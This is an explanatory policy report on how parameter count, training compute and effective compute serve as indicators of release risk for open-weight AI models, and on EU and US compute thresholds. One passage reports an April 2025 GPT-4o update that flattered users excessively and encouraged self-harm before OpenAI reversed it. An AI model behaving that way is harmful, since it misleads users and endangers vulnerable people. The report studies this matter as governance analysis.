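# Alternatives to parameter count as indicators of release risk for open models

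## What a release-risk indicator must do, and where parameter count fails

A release-risk indicator is a measurable quantity that developers and regulators use as a stand-in for danger when they decide whether to make an AI model's weights public. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The danger that matters for the decision, which this report calls "hazard", is the serious harm that people could do with the public weights after any modification they can afford.

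For several years, the most convenient indicator was parameter count, the number of trained numerical values in a model. It is easy to find out and to write into law, and larger models have usually been more capable than smaller ones of the same generation. But developers keep learning to fit more ability into a given size, so parameter count has become a less reliable indicator of hazard. Possible replacements include the computing power used in training, scores on tests of dangerous skills, and the cost of running the model.

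The choice of indicator matters more as open models approach the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on a common scale and measured the gap in days. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

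### What a release makes public

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The company can filter requests and answers, check identities, monitor for misuse and ban accounts. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them on a private or rented machine. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still refuses them after its weights are downloaded, though further training can remove this habit.

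A release is also permanent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open weights have "no undo button". Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. Hosting sites can delete their copy of a file, but people who already have it can pass it on. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied open weights for the White House, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

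Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a released one. An indicator therefore has to identify a dangerous model before its release.

### What the count counts

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so its total parameter count is larger than the number used per token.

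Two common techniques make parameter count even less reliable as an indicator. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but leaves the count unchanged. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with fewer parameters.

These numbers can differ widely, as they do for Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released on November 20, 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives three figures: 26.4 billion total parameters, 3.4 billion active for each token, and 5.4 billion "weight activations", which exceed the active parameters because the model runs its middle layers three times per token. Most of the weights use a 4-bit format, so the model takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. It would need about 53 gigabytes at the more usual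 16 bits per parameter.

### Parameter count as a legal line

The best-known legal use of parameter count was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under the order (Federal Register, 2023), a model had to be trained on broad data, apply across a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition applied even to models with safeguards against such uses.

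A model had to meet every condition in the definition, so one with 5 billion parameters would have fallen outside it however dangerous it was. NTIA, whose study the order had commissioned, gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as its example of what the definition left out. The order's interim reporting duty was based on training compute instead. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 has its own category, "covered frontier models", which the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

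European law gives parameter count a less decisive role. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 98*, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as showing "significant generality". This criterion concerns breadth of use and has little to do with danger. Parameter count comes closer to a risk indicator in *Annex XIII*, which lists what the European Commission must take into account when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. The list begins with the number of parameters and also includes the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission has to weigh these together, so a low count alone does not exempt a model.

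The European Commission has since moved to training compute as its measure of whether a model is general-purpose. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets an indicative compute threshold that corresponds to roughly a billion parameters. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the reason that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples "into a single number".

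### Small models that outscore large ones

The same developer's models provide a recent test of parameter count. Inkling-Small, released on July 30, 2026, has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini came out less than four months later with about a tenth as many total parameters. It scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many evaluations of general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Inkling-Small scored 13, calculated from the firm's report that a third model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31, 18 points higher than Inkling-Small (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

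Part of the gain came from working longer on each task. Inkling 2 Mini produced about 152,000 tokens per task on the index, and Inkling-Small about 37,000. The firm's rough measure of computation, tokens multiplied by active parameters, suggests that Inkling 2 Mini, the smaller model, used nearly twice as much computation per task. Parameter count does not capture this difference. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trend, with improvements increasingly coming from techniques applied after initial training, including the use of more computing power when the model is run.

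Total and active parameter counts can rank the same two models in opposite order. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, released on March 2, 2026, is a dense model with 9 billion parameters. According to its model card, it outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released about seven months earlier, by 81.7 to 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 82.5 to 80.8 on the broader MMLU-Pro test. *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B Outperforms OpenAI's 120B on Graduate-Level Reasoning*, from awesome-ai-radar, presents this as a win for a model thirteen times smaller, which is correct by total parameters. But gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 5 billion parameters active per token, so Qwen3.5-9B is the larger model by active parameters.

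The American definition did not settle which parameter count to use, though the word "contains" suggests the total. Inkling 2 Mini would plausibly have met the size condition with its total of 26.4 billion, but not with either of the lower counts.

These are single cases, and developers choose flattering comparisons. The broader evidence points the same way. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced a measure called capability density:

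capability density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

A model's effective size is the smallest number of parameters with which a reference model would match its performance, and its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that rate held for a year, the parameters needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 12, for example from 10 billion when a law took effect to about 0.8 billion a year later. The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 5,000 models, found that the parameters needed fell by up to a factor of 10 in one year. It also addresses hazard more directly than a benchmark score can, by simulating the computing power someone would need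 for a set of socially harmful campaigns, many of which would run easily on consumer hardware.

Small size may even make a dangerous model riskier to release. Large models tend to run in commercial data centers, as NTIA observes, and legal measures such as takedown requests are easier to enforce there than on a laptop.

### What size still predicts

Parameter count still tracks how many facts a model holds. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, chosen so that nobody could reason their way to the answers, and tested open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Across 93 of these models, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count accounted for 67 percent of the variation and active parameter count for 41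 percent. Li also found no sign that newer models hold more facts at a given size, although the density law predicts a clear rise. Obscure facts apparently cannot be compressed into fewer parameters the way skills such as reasoning can.

Thinking Machines saw the same split in its own experiments. Extra passes through the layers improved results on long documents but not on tests of knowledge.

So size may still be a useful indicator where the hazard depends on rare technical knowledge that the model itself must hold. How useful is unclear, because a model with a search tool can look up what it does not store, as Inkling 2 Mini does to make up for its limited knowledge. Özcan and colleagues argue that size is no longer a perfect measure of capability or risk but remains a proxy, since substantially larger models are often more capable. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open text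 models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Parameter count probably still sorts models roughly over a range that wide, but legal thresholds have to separate models that are much closer in size.

### Three tests for an indicator

Parameter count became popular because it does very well in one respect, but it falls short in others. Three tests distinguish its strength from its weaknesses, and they apply equally to any replacement.

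An indicator should be measurable, which depends on who can obtain its value, when, and with what error. Parameter count is nearly ideal in this respect because the developer fixes it before training starts, and anyone who downloads the weights can check it exactly. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, model providers must also give the number to companies building on their models. For closed models, Li's method can estimate parameter count only to within a factor of about three in either direction, which makes it harder to compare an open model with closed ones.

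An indicator of release risk must be measurable before a model's weights are public, which rules out some candidates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses several kinds of threshold, including a model's performance at finding software vulnerabilities and its number of commercial users. Developers can measure the first before release but not the second, which would be hard to establish for an open-weight model even afterwards.

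An indicator should also be predictive, meaning that it ranks models by hazard. Once somebody sets a threshold, the indicator can go wrong in two ways. A missed hazard is a dangerous model that it clears, and a false alarm is a harmless model that it flags. Each has a rate:

missed-hazard rate = dangerous models cleared ÷ all dangerous models

false-alarm rate = harmless models flagged ÷ all harmless models

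Lowering the threshold reduces the rate of missed dangerous models but raises the rate of false alarms. Only a better indicator can reduce both. A threshold of 10 billion total parameters falls just above Qwen3.5-9B and far below gpt-oss-120b. If the two models are about equally hazardous, this threshold either misses Qwen3.5-9B because both are dangerous or raises a false alarm about gpt-oss-120b because neither is. Scores on science questions can't establish that the models are equally hazardous, because the questions measure general ability rather than skill at causing harm.

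An indicator's relationship to risk also has to last. A size threshold that sorted models well in 2023 will miss more dangerous models each year if the size needed for a given skill keeps shrinking.

Indicators are difficult to check because nobody observes hazard directly. NTIA warned that evidence of risk might arise only after the models are released. In practice, researchers judge an indicator against one they trust more, such as a test in which experts try to draw out a model's dangerous skills, so any errors in the trusted measure also affect their judgment of the indicator.

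Finally, an indicator should resist gaming, meaning that it should be hard to change its value while the hazard stays the same. Parameter count can be fairly easy to game. A developer facing a limit of 10 billion parameters could distill a larger model into one with 9 billion, and would have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

### Triggers and verdicts

How well an indicator must do on these tests depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Crossing some thresholds triggers further study, such as a round of testing by outside experts, while crossing others decides whether the release goes ahead. An indicator that triggers further study should be inexpensive, available early and unlikely to miss a dangerous model, but many false alarms are acceptable because each one leads only to more testing. When the indicator decides the release, a false alarm keeps a useful model from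 the public, and a missed hazard cannot be undone.

The Commission uses a compute threshold to identify general-purpose models, but the law firm Freshfields explains that there are exceptions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can still qualify if it is broadly competent.

Thresholds often have purposes besides separating safe models from dangerous ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) mentions sparing small companies, giving everyone a clear rule and concentrating enforcement on the likeliest sources of risk. It stresses that the reason for such thresholds is not that other models are incapable of causing systemic risk, and it argues that the AI Act should openly separate the question of which models can cause systemic risk from the question of which ones to regulate.

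A trigger for examination can easily become a verdict on safety. If a model below the threshold isn't examined, its release goes ahead by default, as if it had been found safe. A regulator who relied only on a threshold of 10 billion parameters would have examined gpt-oss-120b and let Qwen3.5-9B through unexamined.

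## Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Lawmakers increasingly use training compute instead of parameter count, but the same amount of it produces a more capable model every year. Some researchers and developers therefore use effective compute, which adjusts the total for better training methods.

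### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another.

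Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B are open-weight models trained on almost equal amounts of data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and reported that it has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, a year earlier and trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

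Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B used almost 13 times as much training compute as Kimi K2, but Kimi K2 scores higher on common tests. By the developers' own figures, Kimi K2 scored about 81 percent on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 405B about 73 percent. Total parameter count ranks the pair correctly, since Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but the year between the releases probably explains the difference better than size does.

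Designs that reuse layers, such as Inkling 2 Mini, make it less clear what N should be. Using its 3.4 billion active parameters would give about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP per trillion training tokens. Using its 5.4 billion weight activations gives 3.2 × 10²², which is closer to the actual compute used.

A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran and the speed they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at peak speed. At that rate, training Kimi K2 would have taken about 16,000 of these chips one week. Real training runs need more chips or more time because chips rarely reach peak speed.

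### The case for compute and its critics

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Their case depends mainly on three links between compute and risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them more heavily. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

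The AI developer Cohere thinks the links are too loose to support a threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab. It lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, such as removing duplicate or low-quality text from the data, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, and giving it tools. It also cites research in which performance on some tasks fell as training compute rose. Heim and Koessler acknowledge these cases but note that performance on some of the tasks recovered in still larger models.

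Cohere's main example is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model that performs worse than much smaller ones such as Llama 3 8B. This is mostly an argument against parameter count. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so the 6ND estimate of training compute is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Compute still ranks the two models wrongly, but by a smaller margin.

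Cohere also disputes the link between capability and risk, arguing that harm depends on the training data, where and how people use the model, and the developer's safety work. Heim and Koessler agree that context matters a great deal and add two factors, the number of malicious actors and society's ability to withstand attacks. But some of Cohere's factors matter less once the weights are public, because the developer no longer controls how people use or modify the model.

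Hooker also warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that regulators can update the thresholds, and that the criticism misjudges their purpose. In their scheme, compute is an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards a model needs.

Another of their premises is that developers know a model's compute in advance. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft during training, before there is a finished model to test. Knowing the compute in advance is less useful for a release decision, because by then the developer can test the finished model.

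Compute is also easy to measure, since the calculation needs only a few figures the developer already has. Cohere objects that the method for counting FLOP is technically uncertain. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists, but they think the details matter little while the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for models whose compute differs by a factor of ten, but for a model just below a threshold, the choice of method could decide whether anyone examines it.

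Outsiders cannot always verify how much compute a developer used to train an open-weight model. Heim and Koessler describe verification by companies that rent out computing power, which can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. A developer that trains in its own data centers has no such provider to confirm its usage. The published weights don't help much, because they don't show how many tokens the developer used in training.

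Compute also tracks cost, which helps regulators avoid burdening small companies. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. At those prices, the final training run of Kimi K2 would have cost about $2 million. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so smaller developers gradually become able to afford training runs that cross a fixed threshold.

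### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put older and newer models on the same scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it in this way:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

The efficiency factor is how many times more compute an older reference method would need to reach the same capability. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the reference method achieved with 10²⁵, the factor is 10.

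Kimi K2 is again the example, with Llama 3.1 405B, from a year earlier, as the reference. If efficiency improved by a factor of 3 in that year, Kimi K2's effective compute was about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. A factor of 10 gives 3 × 10²⁵, slightly below Llama's figure, and a factor of 20 gives 6 × 10²⁵. The two models are equal at a factor of about 13. Since Kimi K2 scored higher, the true factor for this pair was presumably larger than 13. The estimate of effective compute depends heavily on the factor, and one pair of models from two different companies can't establish a general rate.

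Researchers estimate the factor mainly in two ways. One is to choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the compute required fell. This estimate can be far off when it is based on few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

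The other way is to fit a statistical model to many releases at once. To do this, researchers need a measure of capability that still works after individual tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this relationship:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Putting capability on one scale let the researchers compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not really true. On a coding benchmark, for example, Claude models did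 better than their overall capability predicted.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and others (2024) put the gain from pretraining at 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar figures, including a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16× or 60×, depending on how it averaged across capability levels. Epoch AI collected these and other estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

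| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

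MIRI's figure is for "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. This is probably the most relevant kind for open-weight models, since they usually follow closed ones. But the range is too wide for a regulator to adjust a threshold with any confidence. To keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP equally strict after two years, a regulator would have to lower it to 2.5 × 10²⁵ if the gain were 2× a year, or to 4 × 10²² if it were 50× a year. The lower figure is about a seventy-fifth of Kimi K2's training compute.

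A single factor also probably can't apply to models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. The paper accounts for a total gain of 6,930× by 2023 and attributes close to 90 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more as compute grows. Both figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP or less to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the pattern holds, though, a factor measured on the largest models will overstate the effective compute of small ones.

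Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They combined training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. Together they made it about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text.

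Developers have used effective compute mainly to decide when to retest their models. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of the same year called for them after every doubling. Anthropic also estimated that improvements after pretraining add about 3× a year, though Epoch AI notes that the company called this estimate informal and gave no reasoning. With constant physical compute, effective compute would rise fourfold in two years if efficiency doubled each year, and in about four months if efficiency rose 50× a year.

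A developer can make better estimates than these public ones by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. An outsider cannot repeat the comparison without the full training recipe. Effective compute is therefore a more useful trigger inside a company than in a law. Heim and Koessler similarly consider it a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure.

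### Compute that the total misses

A joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter describes three problems for policies based on training compute. Some kinds of training raise capability much more per operation than others. Developers also spend compute on work that the usual totals leave out. And a model's abilities in use depend partly on the tools and computing power people give it after training.

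Reinforcement learning shows most clearly that some uses of compute improve a model more than others. After pretraining, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o this way, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The new model, which also reasoned for longer before answering, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, with a fifth of the compute used to train its base model.

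In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. That advice is now outdated, because Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Including this compute in the total helps, but each operation in reasoning training still counts the same as one in pretraining.

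Measuring pretraining more directly doesn't solve this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss reflects better data and methods as well as more compute, so it captures gains that a FLOP count misses. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

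OpenAI's loss data also suggest that older estimates of efficiency may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better methods and larger training runs could each explain part of this acceleration. The estimates in the table come from models released before it began.

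Distillation creates a different gap, because much of the compute goes into another model. The full total includes training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student, but the usual count covers only the student's training. In an early example from Epoch AI's article, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a private teacher and 10²⁴ to train an open-weight student, the student's total is a poor guide to what the model can do.

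Epoch AI points out that distillation cannot by itself take a student beyond its teacher's capabilities. This limits distillation's effect on the frontier of AI, but releasing a student with most of a dangerous teacher's skills could still add a great deal of risk if the teacher's weights are private.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that other models write, raises a similar problem. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text by the stronger GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took computation equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. A rule that counts this computation may still miss related uses of AI. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria, and Epoch AI says that current counting rules do not neatly capture the compute behind them. The 6ND estimate for Kimi K2, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, includes none of that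 compute. Developers also train separate reward models to grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the standard totals leave out that compute.

Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after a release. Epoch AI's examples are o3, which does much better with tools than without, and Claude Code, which gives Claude models access to outside tools and databases. The company behind a closed model decides which tools to offer and how long the model may work on a task. With an open-weight model, each user makes those choices and can improve on them for years while the model's training compute stays the same.

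Epoch AI still sees some use for compute thresholds, because developers can plan compute in advance, auditors can check it later, and the most advanced capabilities will probably still appear in the models with the highest compute. But it doubts that lowering the thresholds from time to time will be enough, because the training process is changing. Compute totals are therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which to skip.

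### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the computing power used to train the company's Claude models. He said that most of the models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and some used considerably less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement. AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

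The disclosure is strong evidence that compute predicts capability poorly across time. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of three of McCandlish's upper limit, but the Claude models of 2026 are far more capable. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that compute had tracked frontier progress less closely than people expected.

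He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, the same amount of compute can produce models of different capability at different companies, even in the same year. Many estimates of the efficiency factor assume that every developer has equally good methods at a given time. Epoch AI's author made that assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it clearly false. By one critic's calculation, efficiency might have grown up to nine times more slowly than the paper estimated.

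The size of a single training run is a poor measure of a developer's total effort. For example, Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July through September 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 1 percent of that. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other training. The experiments help produce better methods that let later models use less compute.

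McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. backslashN (2026) reports in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is still unclear whether the figure covers synthetic data, reward models and the training of any teacher models. Without this information, nobody can properly compare the Claude figure with a 6ND estimate for an open-weight model.

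With the word "most", the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post. In that case, a threshold at that level would have covered the models that matter most. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would now need about 10²⁶. If these guesses are right, a threshold that covers the first model at a new level of capability could miss later models that match it.

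McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The lower threshold would cover Llama 3.1 405B and more Claude models. Kimi K2, which outscored that Llama model with a thirteenth of the compute, would still fall below it.

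## How compute thresholds in law apply to open-weight releases

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which developers must test their models, publish documents and report incidents. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. These laws do not forbid developers to publish the weights of models above the threshold. However, an open-weight developer has to meet most of these duties before or at release, because afterwards it has little control over the model.

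### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

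The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can come months before a release.

A provider can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

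The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include size and compute as well as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. It presumes that a model has a large reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, which people can often download without registering. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

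The Commission could therefore still add Kimi K2, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to the category, whereas a model above the threshold is included by default.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would stop only official distribution.

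### The open-source exemption

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU do not need to appoint a representative there.

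To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and can't charge for the model. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a license fails this test if it limits use to research, bans commercial use, or requires large companies to obtain separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate license. However, the guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions, such as a ban on uses that seriously threaten public safety.

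A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP therefore adds more duties for an open-source provider than for a closed one, because the open-source provider takes on the documentation duties as well as the systemic-risk duties.

### What counts, and when a modifier becomes a provider

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. The European total covers all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under the guidelines, providers can calculate the total from hardware use or from the model's size and training data, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

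The guidelines also cover people who modify somebody else's model. A modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

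For two open-weight models, the rule gives these limits:

Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Kimi K2: 3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

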